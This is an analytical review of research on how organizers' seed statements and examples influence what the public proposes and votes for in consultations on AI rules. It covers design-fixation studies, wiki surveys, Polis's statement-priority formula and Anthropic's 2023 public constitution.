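The experiments on social media, jobs, voting issues and self-driving cars concern attitudes, while those on food, ethnicity, multitasking and the experiences of Medicaid recipients concern facts. The most important difference is that facts can be checked, at least in principle. A person either ate duck last month or didn't, so researchers can ask whether an example made her answer more accurate. They can't check her opinion about what an AI should value in the same way. Kalton and Schuman point out that split-ballot experiments on opinions therefore show whether answers depend on the question, but usually not which version of it is best. If an example about loneliness leads more people to propose rules about companionship, it may have reminded them of something they care about or given them the idea, and researchers can't tell which from the number of proposals.

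Some of the findings about facts probably carry over to values. A question about values is more like the one on ancestry than the one on Hispanic origin, because most people hold many values and will write down only a few. Examples are likely to affect which values they choose, as well as how they word them. The result for atypical foods suggests that a sample rule against helping people build weapons would change little, since many people would think of that anyway. A sample rule about how a chatbot should treat someone who is grieving could have a larger effect.

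Opinions may also be easier to influence than memories when people have never considered the subject. Schuman and Presser asked for views on two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have known about, and 30% of people gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer gave one. People without a settled view have little to base an answer on except the question, including any examples in it.

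Organizers who ask the public for AI rules give people a few sample answers and then ask them to write their own. None of the attitude experiments did this. The card in the job experiment was a stronger intervention because it offered a complete set of answers and people only had to pick one, so its effect is probably closer to an upper limit on how much a sample rule would change people's proposals. A wiki survey falls in between, since participants vote on a list but can also add to it.

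## Do examples narrow what people propose?

Proposing a rule for a chatbot requires inventing one, so it is in some ways more like designing a product than answering a survey question about food or ancestry. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and engineers have run experiments in which one group gets a design problem with a sample solution and another gets only the problem. People who see the sample usually copy parts of it, often without meaning to. The effect on the quality of their ideas is less consistent.

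### Copying by accident

Jansson and Smith reported the first of these experiments in 1991. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup, and gave half of them a drawing of a sample design. According to *Design Fixation* (Condoor and LaVoie, 2007), the experimenters said the drawing was meant to show the format of the answer, which is also a common reason for showing people a sample rule.

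Smith writes in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that students who had seen a sample drawing produced as many designs as students who hadn't, but were far more likely to include the sample's features, even the bad ones. The sample measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. The experimenters pointed out these flaws and told students not to use straws or mouthpieces, but students who had seen the sample still included them. Professional engineers also copied from samples.

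Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, gave 94 psychology students two more open-ended tasks. The students had 20 minutes to invent as many new toys as they could, and another 20 to invent creatures for an imaginary planet just like Earth. Before each task, 50 of the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The sample toys all had a ball, used electronics and involved a lot of physical activity, and the sample creatures all had antennae, a tail and four legs.

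| Feature shared by the examples | Average share of designs with it, without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toys: ball | 11% | 31% |
| Toys: physical activity | 23% | 39% |
| Toys: electronics | 30% | 35% |
| Creatures: antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creatures: tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creatures: four legs | 14% | 19% |

The differences for electronics and four legs could be due to chance. Examples did not change the number of designs people produced, which was about three per task in both groups. In a second experiment, a 23-minute gap between the examples and the task did not significantly reduce the copying.

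A third experiment tested whether people copied because they thought they were supposed to. Its 80 participants, split into four groups, invented creatures. On average, each of the three features appeared in 16% of the designs by people who saw no examples and 25% of those by people who saw them without further instructions. The figure was 33% in a group told to be as different from the examples as possible and 44% in a group asked for ideas like the examples. Smith and colleagues conclude that the copying is unintentional.

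With 20 people in each group, the gap between 25% and 33% could easily be chance, and even the gap between 16% and 25% wasn't statistically significant this time. The instruction was also vague, so someone could draw a transparent creature with wings and a tail and think it was as different as possible. The experiment is good evidence that a general request for originality doesn't prevent copying, but it is less informative about whether people can avoid a particular feature when told to. Jansson and Smith's students couldn't, though later experiments with such warnings have had mixed results. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, had some success teaching teams of master's students about fixation, which reduced the number of elements they copied.

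*How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* (Marsh, 1996) found the same kind of copying in three more experiments. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), the features that the examples shared all suggested hostility, and people came up with hostile features that none of the examples had. Similarly, seeds about weapons, hate speech and fraud might lead participants to propose rules against stalking. An organizer who looked only for near-copies of the seeds would miss that influence.

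Samples don't always have this effect. Purcell, Williams and Gero, in *Fixation Effects*, repeated the original design experiment and found fixation only when both the sample and the designers' discipline were the same as in 1991. Copying may not depend on having relevant training, though, since Condoor and LaVoie mention a later replication with students in an introductory psychology course. It is hard to predict from these results which sample rules the general public would copy.

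### Fewer subjects, but often better ideas

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories than people who saw none, but their ideas were more novel. Ideas that copied more from the examples also tended to be of higher quality. Examples improved novelty and quality more when they were fewer and less common, so a single uncommon example helped most.

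People can consider fewer topics and still be more original. Sio and colleagues suggest that this happens because an unusual example stops people from moving between different parts of a problem and leads them to search one remote part thoroughly. Suppose a participant has time to write six rules for a chatbot. Without an example, she might write one each about privacy, honesty, violence, children, bias and jobs, as many other people would. After seeing an example about how a chatbot should treat someone who is grieving, she might write four about bereavement, illness and divorce. She would soon run out of obvious things to say about those topics, so her later rules would be more specific and less like anyone else's.

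The meta-analysis measured how varied each person's ideas were, but an organizer cares about the variety across all participants. If a thousand people see the sample about grief, many may write about the same few situations. Each rule could then be unusual compared with what people write unprompted, while the thousand lists combined cover less than they would have without the sample. The kind of example that helps designers most would therefore be a poor choice for a public consultation, unless participants saw different examples.

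Quality is also harder to judge for values than for designs. A measuring cup fails if it overflows, and a designer who borrows a working part from a sample has made progress, but there is no comparable test for a rule about AI. If the organizer's staff rate the proposals, they may prefer rules that resemble their own samples, and copying would then seem to improve quality even if the rules were no better. Examples can still help people write clearer rules within the project's scope, as Anthropic hoped its seeds would, but clarity and scope are only part of a rule's quality.

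Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, offer a less worrying reason why examples reduce variety. People usually think of common ideas first and more distant ones later. If the examples are common ideas, they cover answers that people would otherwise have given themselves. For instance, a participant who would have proposed rules about privacy, honesty and loneliness might see the first two on a list of examples and write only the third, but the list and her answer together still cover all three. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories than people who saw them after twenty minutes, as this explanation predicts.

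This could explain much of the loss of variety, but not why people copied antennae and leaky straws. An organizer can check for it by counting the subjects covered by the examples and the proposals together. If the combined list is as varied as the one from people who saw no examples, participants have mostly just left out subjects the examples already covered. The examples still change who gets the credit, since the organizer appears to have raised privacy and the public only loneliness.

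How an organizer presents the examples can also matter. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, a 2019 study, compared designers who received the same statements as ideas, as requirements, or as requirements ranked by priority. Across two experiments with 76 people, designs were less original when the statements were presented with more structure, but both requirements groups produced more practical designs than the ideas group. "The AI should be obedient to the user" reads more like a requirement than an idea, so people may keep closer to it than if the organizer had called it one person's suggestion.

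### Timing and variety in online crowds

Public consultations on AI usually happen online, where participants can see what others have written. Design contests often work this way too. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarizes research comparing contests where designers could see the leading entries with contests where entries stayed hidden. The open contests produced designs that were better on average but much less original. But seeing examples doesn't always improve quality. In a crowdsourcing experiment described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), people who saw example photographs came up with fewer and worse final ideas than people who saw none.

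Some of this variation may depend on when the examples appear. Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues, in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, asked online workers to think of products that could use a touch-sensitive display made of fabric. They had 15 minutes, and the analysis covered 97 of them:

| When people saw examples | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|
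| After 30 seconds without typing | 13.8 |
| Whenever they asked | 10.9 |
| Never | 10.9 |
| At the start and every three minutes | 8.8 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that examples on a fixed schedule are worse than none. It does suggest that examples work better when people have run out of ideas than when the examples interrupt them. People who could ask for examples had more novel ideas than those who saw none, and they borrowed more from the examples than people who got them after a pause. But Siangliulue and colleagues left out 7 of the 26 people who could ask for examples, because those 7 had asked once or not at all. The 19 who remained may simply have been more interested in the task.

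In a second experiment, reported in *Toward Collaborative Ideation at Scale*, Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues had people write birthday messages for a firefighter turning 50. To choose diverse examples, they asked other people which of two messages was more like a third, used the answers to place the messages on a map, and picked messages that lay far apart. People who saw diverse sets wrote more diverse messages than people who saw random sets, and people who saw especially creative examples wrote more creative messages. But more creative examples did not make the messages more diverse, so an organizer who picks the best-written sample rules shouldn't expect a wider range of proposals.

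None of these experiments asked people to propose moral principles or rules for AI. The closest task is probably in Kiyokawa's *Exposure to the ideas of others in idea generation*, where 123 people listed ways to increase turnout while seeing other people's ideas constantly, intermittently or not at all. The same design would suit an experiment on AI rules. For now, the evidence on toys, cups and birthday messages supports a fairly general expectation that people will borrow from the samples they see, but organizers can't use it to predict how much. People who already have a moral conviction may hold on to it more firmly than to an idea for a toy.

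### Examples written by AI

An organizer can now have a language model draft seed statements in seconds. Some evidence suggests that a model's suggestions can change people's opinions as well as their wording. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Those participants' posts and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side.

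A writing assistant is more intrusive than a list of seeds, because it suggests the next words while a person is still forming a sentence. People who accept the suggestions also end up making an argument themselves, which may be part of what persuades them. A seed list therefore probably affects opinions less. But the survey answers matter for any organizer who has people write proposals with a model's help and then vote, since the help could influence both what they propose and how they vote.

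The evidence on variety is mixed. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people submitted a creative idea after seeing examples from humans or from AI, and their ideas became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from AI, the ideas became more diverse as a group, and diversity grew faster, but individual ideas were no more creative. The study compared AI examples with human ones, so it doesn't show that AI examples are better than none. In other experiments, where people wrote or brainstormed with a model's help, their texts and ideas often became more alike.

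Both results could be right. AI examples can give a group ideas its members wouldn't have had, while people who each consult the same model tend to get similar suggestions. If organizers in several countries ask the same model for seeds, they may start from nearly the same list. Their participants could then reach similar conclusions partly for that reason, and the agreement would look like independent evidence of what people everywhere want. If a developer uses its own model, the model may well suggest the values the developer trained it on. If participants then vote for those seeds, the process will return the developer's existing principles with the public's approval.

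## Do wiki surveys outgrow their seed statements?

Participants in a wiki survey can add their own statements, so a poor list of seeds doesn't have to decide the result. If enough people add statements, the seeds become a small part of the list. Researchers have recorded how often this happens and how well seeds do in the voting, but they know much less about whether seeds change what participants write.

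### Choosing between two ideas

On All Our Ideas, the website that Salganik and Levy created, each survey has one question and a pool of possible answers. A respondent picks the better of two answers or clicks "I can't decide", and she can stop after one vote or go on for hundreds. She can also submit her own ideas, which join the pool if the organizer approves them. The website picks the pairs, so she can't just keep voting for her favorite idea.

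An idea's score is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer that idea to another chosen at random from the pool. The website adds one to the idea's wins and one to its losses, then takes the wins as a percentage of the total. A new idea therefore starts at 50, and an idea with 29 wins and 9 losses scores 75. Because the score compares an idea with the rest of the pool, many weak suggestions from the public would raise every seed's score without changing anyone's opinion of the seeds.

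For their published results, Salganik and Levy used a slower statistical model that estimates how much each respondent values every idea, relying on other people's votes for ideas the respondent never saw. The model has to estimate a lot, because New York's final pool of 269 ideas makes 36,046 possible pairs, more than the 31,893 responses the city collected. The two methods still gave very similar scores.

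Seeds have a head start because they collect votes from the first day. If the website picked pairs completely at random, seeds would end up with more votes and therefore more precise scores. Salganik and Levy therefore made pairs with few votes more likely to appear. A pair's chance of appearing is proportional to 1/(votes + 1), up to a limit. A pair with no votes is ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine.

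This rule helps new ideas catch up, but respondents who have already left can't vote on them, so the model has to assume they would have voted much like later respondents. An idea that arrives near the end may also appear too few times to get a precise score. *Global Consensus From Clinicians Regarding Low Back Pain Outcome Indicators* (Wong, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey in which one idea arrived a week before voting closed. It appeared 55 times, compared with 585 for the median idea.

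### Eight of the top ten

New York's survey on making the city greener ran for about four months from October 2010. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, ran one for a month that autumn. It asked people around the world about "the most important action we need to take in education today". Salganik and Levy helped set up both surveys and report these results:

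| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Seeds in the final pool | 25 | 54 |
| Ideas that respondents submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Ideas that the organizer accepted | 244 | 231 |
| Respondents' share of the final pool | 91% | 81% |
| Respondents' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |
| Number expected by chance | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Salganik and Levy don't give the percentages or the numbers expected by chance, but both can be calculated from their counts. They present the eight and the seven as a strength of the method, because a survey limited to the organizers' own ideas would have missed them. That is fair, since a respondent suggested the most popular idea in New York, which was to keep the drinking water clean by banning fracking, a way of drilling for oil and gas, in the area the water comes from.

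The top tens are not evidence that respondents' ideas were better than the seeds. Respondents wrote most of the ideas in each survey, so if authorship made no difference, about nine of the top ten would have been theirs in New York and about eight for the OECD. The actual counts were eight and seven. In New York, 8% of the seeds reached the top ten, compared with 3.3% of respondents' ideas. For the OECD, the figures were 5.6% and 3.0%. Chance could easily explain these differences. Ten ideas drawn at random would include at least two seeds 24% of the time in New York, and at least three seeds 29% of the time for the OECD.

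Respondents' ideas scored lower than the seeds on average but took most of the top-ten places. Salganik and Levy's explanation is that there were many more of these ideas and their scores varied more, which also put some of them in the lowest places. Salganik later wrote in a textbook that uploaded ideas score better than seeds in many wiki surveys. In these two cases, that is true of the number of ideas at the top but not of the average score.

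The top-scoring ideas matter most to an organizer who wants a short list of principles, and few seeds were among them in either survey, so the seeds' direct effect was modest. Some of the respondents' successful ideas were new to the organizers. New York's staff might not have prioritized connecting docked ships to the electricity grid so that they don't run their engines, because the idea involves both energy and freight. Other ideas were familiar but worded differently. A member of the Mayor's Office said that the office would have written about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking. OECD staff liked "Teach to think, not to regurgitate" because they would never have phrased it that way. Respondents evidently didn't always copy the organizers' style, though these examples come from the highest-scoring ideas and may not be typical.

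### Why the two cases can't show an indirect effect

All of New York's respondents saw ideas from a pool that began with the same 25 seeds, so there was no comparable group with different seeds. The seed about making big buildings more energy-efficient may have led some people to write about insulation and others to leave buildings out, but nobody can tell from the results whether it did either.

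Screening submissions makes the effect even harder to see. New York accepted 53% of the ideas that respondents submitted, and the OECD accepted 43%. Both rejected duplicates and ideas they considered inappropriate. A near-copy of a seed is the clearest sign that someone borrowed from it, but organizers remove near-copies as duplicates. They also remove a seeded idea that a respondent came up with independently, so the results understate how much respondents and organizers agreed.

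The counts also make the line between seeds and respondents' ideas look clearer than it was. The OECD started with 60 seeds and later deactivated six. Salganik and Levy explain that 25 of the 60 came from people who had tried the survey in an internal pilot. In New York, the Mayor's Office uploaded some ideas that residents had written on paper at community meetings. These residents may not have seen the seeds, so their ideas could have served as a rough comparison with those from the website, but the city didn't record which ideas came from the meetings.

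Wong and colleagues published all the ideas in their back pain survey, which makes it easier to look for borrowing. They asked clinicians which changes show that an older patient's back pain has improved. They started with only seven seeds, partly to limit their own influence, and accepted 11 of the 14 ideas that respondents submitted. The pattern resembles the one in New York. Respondents' ideas had a lower average score (45, compared with 54 for the seeds) and a wider range (18 to 72, compared with 32 to 69). Respondents wrote 61% of the ideas and two of the top five, including the most popular one.

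Four of the seven seeds began with "Able to", and so did eight of the 11 accepted ideas. Respondents added "Able to take care of pets" to a list that included "Able to take care of grandkids", and "Able to socialize with friends" to one that already had "Able to meet friends independently". This looks like fixation, or like people learning the format, but "Able to" is also a natural way to describe a patient's recovery. Only eight of the 128 respondents proposed anything, and one of them wrote six of the 14 proposed ideas, so much of the similarity could reflect that person's style.

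This survey also illustrates a direct effect. Wong and colleagues included the seed about grandchildren to test whether measures specific to old age were relevant. It scored 57, and they took this as evidence that clinicians consider such measures important. The clinicians preferred it to most of the alternatives, but they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves.

### How Polis chooses the next statement

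Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, write that the platform aims to shift power over the agenda from the people who run a conversation to those who take part. Participants can't choose which statement they see next, however. The software draws it at random but gives some statements a better chance than others, in proportion to this priority:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

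N is the number of votes a statement has received. A is roughly the share of those votes that were "agree", and P is roughly the share that were "pass". The software adds one to the count of agrees or passes and two to the total, so both shares start at one half. E is larger when a statement separates people with different opinions. The last factor is 9 for a new statement, drops to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1.

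The formula strongly favors new statements. With E held equal, a statement that nobody has voted on is about ten times as likely to appear as one whose 20 votes are evenly split between "agree" and "disagree". The formula also favors statements that people agree with. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to appear as one that everyone disagreed with, according to Lodewijk Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse*. After 30 votes each, it is 961 times as likely. If the first few voters pass on a statement, hardly anyone may see it for a long time.

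The Computational Democracy Project's explanations emphasize different parts of this formula. Its *FAQ* tells organizers that Polis prioritizes divisive statements because they help sort participants into opinion groups. Its *Comment Routing* adds that Polis also prioritizes statements likely to foster consensus. Both are right, since E rewards division and A rewards agreement. But if nearly everyone rejects a statement, Polis soon shows it only rarely.

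Seeds face less of this competition at the start, because the first participants have little else to vote on and will probably see even the unpopular seeds. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements end up with more than their share of votes despite the boost for new ones. Early participants also miss statements added later unless they return. In Gelauff's data, only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably returned.

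### What organizers hear about seeding

Advice on seed statements generally describes them as a way to influence participants, though usually for a good reason. Small and colleagues explain that seeds help set the tone of a conversation. Polis advises organizers to seed both sides of an issue, and those who do will write some statements that most people reject.

*Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a set of notes by an experienced facilitator, compares seeds to the chalk lines on a playing field. If an organizer wants people to feel free to be informal or silly, some of the seeds should be too. The notes recommend beginning seeds with "I feel" or "I believe", so that people know they don't need expertise to contribute. They also recommend leaving obvious gaps for participants to fill. For rules about AI, an organizer might write seeds about privacy and honesty but leave out companionship,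 in the hope that someone will notice. This could fail if people take the seeds as a hint about what to write about.

All of this advice assumes, without measurements, that seeds have an indirect effect. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) are more cautious, warning in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that seeding, moderating and adding statements during a conversation can silence people or bias the results.

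Moderation gives organizers further influence. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises them to reject spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. They can split a statement that contains several ideas and submit the parts as seeds. Under strict moderation, participants see only the statements the organizer has accepted, while under permissive moderation they see every statement until the organizer removes it. Either way, participants don't find out whether the organizer accepted their own statements.

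### Seeds in 119 conversations

Gelauff searched online for Polis conversations with public data and analyzed 119 that had at least 100 voters. They contain about 6.5 million votes and 43,542 statements. The sample isn't random (for example, one Slovak organization ran 22 of the conversations), so the percentages may not hold for Polis in general.

Most conversations outgrew their seed statements in number. Organizers wrote a median of 23 seeds before anyone else voted, close to Anthropic's 21 in 2023. By the end, seeds made up 17.6% of the statements in the median conversation. The share was about 4% or less in a quarter of the conversations and about 32% or more in another quarter, with a high of 77%.

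The seeds' final share understates their share of the statements available while people are voting. If a conversation starts with 23 seeds and grows steadily to 128 statements, the median number in Gelauff's collection, the first participant finds only seeds. Someone who arrives halfway through finds about 75 statements, 30% of them seeds. If people arrive at an even pace, seeds make up about 38% of the available statements for the average participant, compared with 18% at the end. The boost for new statements would lower the seeds' share of the votes, while a rush of participants on the first day would raise it.

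How much a participant sees also depends on the kind of conversation. In 48 of the 119 conversations, people could vote on nearly everything, often because the organizer had accepted few new statements. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements available. In 64 others, the list was much longer, and the median participant voted on 15% of it. The order in which the software shows statements matters much more when the list is long. With a short list, almost everyone sees all the seeds, and participants never see the statements by others that the organizer rejected.

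Gelauff then compared how people voted on statements from different sources, counting only statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author. Most voters agreed with 70.1% of the opening seeds, which the organizer had written beforehand, and with 84.2% of the statements that participants wrote. People disagreed in 29.4% of all votes on opening seeds and in 17.0% of those on participants' statements.

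Moderation may account for some of this difference, because the figure for participants includes only statements that organizers approved. In the conversations for which Gelauff gives the numbers, organizers rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though the share was much lower in a typical conversation. Rejected statements that people had already voted on drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than others in the same conversation with as many votes, mostly because more people passed. The increase in disagreement could be due to chance. Rejecting these statements would therefore raise the participants' rate of agreement, but it probably explains little of the gap in disagreement. Nobody knows how people would have voted on the statements that organizers rejected before anyone saw them.

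### Two readings of the gap

Gelauff offers two possible explanations and does not choose between them. The first, as printed, is that organizers are more willing to write statements that people can agree with. That would produce the opposite of the figures, so Gelauff presumably means statements that people disagree with. The second is that participants see many statements that most people agree with, feel pressure to fit in, and word their own so that a majority would agree. Only the second involves an indirect effect on what people propose.

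The advice to organizers supports the first reading. If an organizer writes a seed for each side of an issue, normally only one of the two can win a majority. If 41% of seeds came in such pairs and the rest did as well as participants' statements, about 70% of all seeds would win a majority, which is the figure Gelauff found. The study doesn't report how many seeds come in opposing pairs. But the facilitator's notes describe the organizer's job as dividing opinion while the crowd looks for agreement, so some organizers seed disagreement on purpose.

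Another, simpler explanation is that participants' statements come from the same group of people who vote on them. This requires neither a plan to divide people nor pressure to agree. Suppose 80% of participants want a chatbot to tell users that it isn't human. If everyone is equally likely to write a statement about this, roughly 80% of those statements will favor it and win a majority. If an organizer writes equally many statements for each side, only half will win. This argument assumes that people write what they believe, but they don't always. From authors' votes on other statements, Gelauff predicts that they would disagree with 18.5% of their own statements that the method could score.

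The second reading is plausible, since people do take hints about what is normal. But early participants mostly see the opening seeds, which are more contested than anything else in the data. If people simply imitated those seeds, their own statements should be contested too. The pressure to agree would have to come from the seeds that do win a majority, or from other participants' statements.

Statements that organizers add later are a useful comparison with the opening seeds, because the same kind of person writes both under different conditions. Organizers added statements later in 61% of the conversations. Most voters agreed with 81.6% of these later seeds, close to the rate for participants' statements. But one conversation supplied half of them, and the rate falls to 77.1% without it. Small and colleagues note that experienced facilitators add statements to test possible points of consensus,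 which would explain why later seeds are less divisive than opening ones. The organizers may also have learned from earlier votes what people agree with, as participants can.

Some later seeds were probably participants' ideas originally. Organizers can't edit a statement on Polis, so to correct one they have to reject it and submit the corrected version as a new seed. Gelauff found that 9.8% of later seeds were near-duplicates of a participant's earlier statement, while only 0.2% closely resembled one that a participant wrote afterward. Participants can therefore influence organizers too, and counting every seed as an organizer's own idea will overstate the organizers' direct effect.

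### An experiment that a software error made possible

The priority formula could also produce part of the gap. An unpopular seed collects many disagreements early on, when Polis has little else to show. An unpopular statement from a participant joins a longer list, and Polis soon shows it less often, so it collects fewer disagreements. Participants' statements would then look more agreeable because Polis rarely shows the disagreeable ones.

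This probably doesn't explain much of the difference in majorities. Among statements with at least one vote from someone other than the author, 80.2% had more agreement than disagreement. The share rises only to 83.6% among those with at least fifty votes. If Polis were hiding many unpopular statements after a few votes, the rise should be larger. The formula could still affect the 29.4% and 17.0% figures, because these count individual votes, and popular statements get more of them.

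Between March 2025 and July 2026, an error in the Polis software gave every statement the same priority. Gelauff suggests using the error as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison that researchers didn't arrange but can still learn from. If the usual priority formula causes the high rates of agreement, those rates should be different in conversations that ran during the error. The study does not include this comparison.

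Researchers would first have to establish which conversations the error affected. The date alone may not be enough to tell, because organizers can run Polis on their own servers, possibly with a different version of the software. The conversations also differ in topic, organizer and participants, so a few unusual ones could distort the comparison. Polis also gave all statements equal priority before January 2018, which might provide a second comparison, though the platform and its users have changed since then.

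Even a clear result would concern the order of statements and not the choice of seeds, because the error changed how often people saw each statement but not how organizers wrote their seeds. If the gap disappeared when all statements had the same priority, the formula would be the likely cause. If it remained, both of Gelauff's readings would still be possible, and participants might also be writing what most of them already think.

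## How much of Anthropic's public constitution came from its seeds?

Anthropic's 2023 Polis conversation began with 21 seed statements, and its result went into training a language model. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference to that result. They reason that the list grew to 275 statements, so only the first few voters were more likely to see seeds than other people's statements. They don't trace individual seeds to the final constitution, but they print the seeds, the statements they merged and the constitution, so readers can check.

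### From 1,127 submissions to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. All of them had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Huang and colleagues screened for this because unscreened participants in pilots had been confused and had submitted off-topic statements. They give much the same reason for using seeds, but they don't describe a pilot that used screening but no seeds. Screening alone might have solved part of the problem.

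The team adapted seven of the 21 seeds from Anthropic's own constitution and wrote the other 14 to cover a wider range of views. They labeled each candidate seed by type, such as good behavior, rights or threats to humanity, and aimed for a rough balance among the types. They labeled eight of the 21 "potentially controversial", including seeds about free speech, democracy and marginalized communities.

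Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions without Anthropic, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275, fewer than a quarter. Moderation could therefore have changed the result far more than seeding could, though much of what the moderators removed was repetition or nonsense.

The team then kept the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded each as an instruction to the grader model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution has 75 of these principles.

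### Support in both groups

Polis had sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. To measure support for a statement, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees with it:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The score ranges from 0 to 1. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", because only agreement counts. With more than two groups, the formula multiplies every group's chance of agreeing, so a small group that strongly objects can give a low score to a statement that most people like. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a related idea, "group informed consensus", or likely approval both inside and outside any given group.

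A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If support was equal in both groups, about 85% of each had to agree. A bare majority was far from enough, since 60% support in each group gives a score of only 0.36, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule.

Anthropic's constitution influenced the public constitution's length as well as some of its seeds. The team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's document, then went down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 ideas too, because they knew their training method worked with a constitution of about that size. *Living constitutions* argues that whoever designs a participatory process makes value-laden choices that nobody has democratically authorized, and this cut-off was one of them.

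### The nine seeds that survived

Comparing the 21 seeds with the 75 principles turns up nine whose wording survived in whole or in part:

| Seed ("The AI...") | Principle ("Choose the response that...") | Adapted from Anthropic's constitution? | Participants' statements merged with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| should be as helpful to the user as possible | is as helpful to the user as possible | No | One, but only the seed's wording remains |
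| should not say racist or sexist things | least encourages racism or sexism, says racist or sexist things... | No | Two |
| should not be threatening or aggressive | is least threatening or aggressive | Yes | None |
| shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else | is least harmful, and least likely to cause harm to the user... | No | One |
| should act in accordance with values of universal human equality | most acts in accordance with values of universal human equality... | Yes | One |
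| should respect the human rights to freedom, universal equality... | most respects the human rights to freedom, universal equality... | Yes | None |
| should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty | Yes | None |
| shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity | is less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity | Yes | One |
| should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity | is least likely to provide information without high confidence... | No | None |

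Nine of the 75 principles (12%) use wording that began as a seed. If training uses all the principles equally often, the grader model applies one of these nine in about one comparison out of eight.

All eight potentially controversial seeds failed, as did four others about political balance, professional advice, humanlike identity and obedience. Group-aware consensus makes it very hard for a controversial statement to pass. For example, someone with a firm view would agree with only one of the two opposing seeds about the common good and individual liberty, so it would be very hard for both to get 85% support.

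The seeds that the team wrote to widen the range of views therefore contributed little wording to the public constitution. In contrast, five of the seven seeds from Anthropic's own constitution passed, and the two that failed were both on the controversial list. Among the seeds not on that list, all five from Anthropic's constitution passed, compared with four of the other eight. With so few seeds, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

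One of the five, the principle on torture, came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights by way of Anthropic. Anthropic prints the numbers 4 and 5 after its own principle on torture and slavery, and these match the Declaration's articles banning slavery and torture. The team turned that principle into a seed, participants voted for it, and it went into the public constitution. Huang and colleagues write that the public's principles appear to be largely "self-generated" rather than taken from other sources, apart from one that resembles Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. That may be true of most of the list, but the principle on torture is another exception.

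### Why removing duplicates favors a seed

If ten participants submit an idea that is already on the list as a seed, and the moderators reject all ten submissions as duplicates, the results don't show that participants had the idea too. The same problem arose in New York's survey. The ten also lose any say in the wording. The seed gets the votes for the idea, and its wording goes into the constitution, where it matters because the grader model works from it. The moderators did let many near-duplicates through, so seeds didn't always keep participants' versions off the list.

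The team removed more repetition after the vote. Three people independently decided which statements to merge and settled their differences by consensus. One participant had written that AI should help the human "as much as they possibly can", which is close to the seed about being as helpful as possible. Huang and colleagues indicate in their table of merged statements that they kept the participant's version, but they print the seed's wording instead. The mismatch may just be a numbering error.

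In four other cases, the merged principle combines a seed with participants' wording. The equality principle, for example, ends with a participant's phrase, "treating everyone equally well". Counting all nine principles as the organizers' work would overstate the seeds' direct effect.

Huang and colleagues considered leaving the duplicates in, which would have preserved majority opinion better in some ways. They removed them partly because Polis may not have shown people similar statements that others had already submitted, so an idea could have gained weight just because several people happened to write it. They say they aren't sure this was the right choice.

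### Did the seeds do better than other statements?

Seeds passed no more often than participants' statements, which suggests that being first didn't give them a large advantage. Nine of the 21 seeds passed, or 43%. Slightly under half of all statements passed, since the median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

The table of merged statements allows a closer estimate. It covers 72 statements that ended up in 34 principles. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 113 of the 275 statements passed, or 41%, which is almost the same as the rate for the seeds.

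However, the average combines very different results for the two kinds of seed. None of the eight controversial seeds passed, compared with nine of the other 13 (69%). That 69% isn't directly comparable with the 41% for all statements, because participants also wrote some controversial statements. But the difference between the two kinds of seed does suggest that an organizer can get seeds into the result by choosing ones that nobody objects to.

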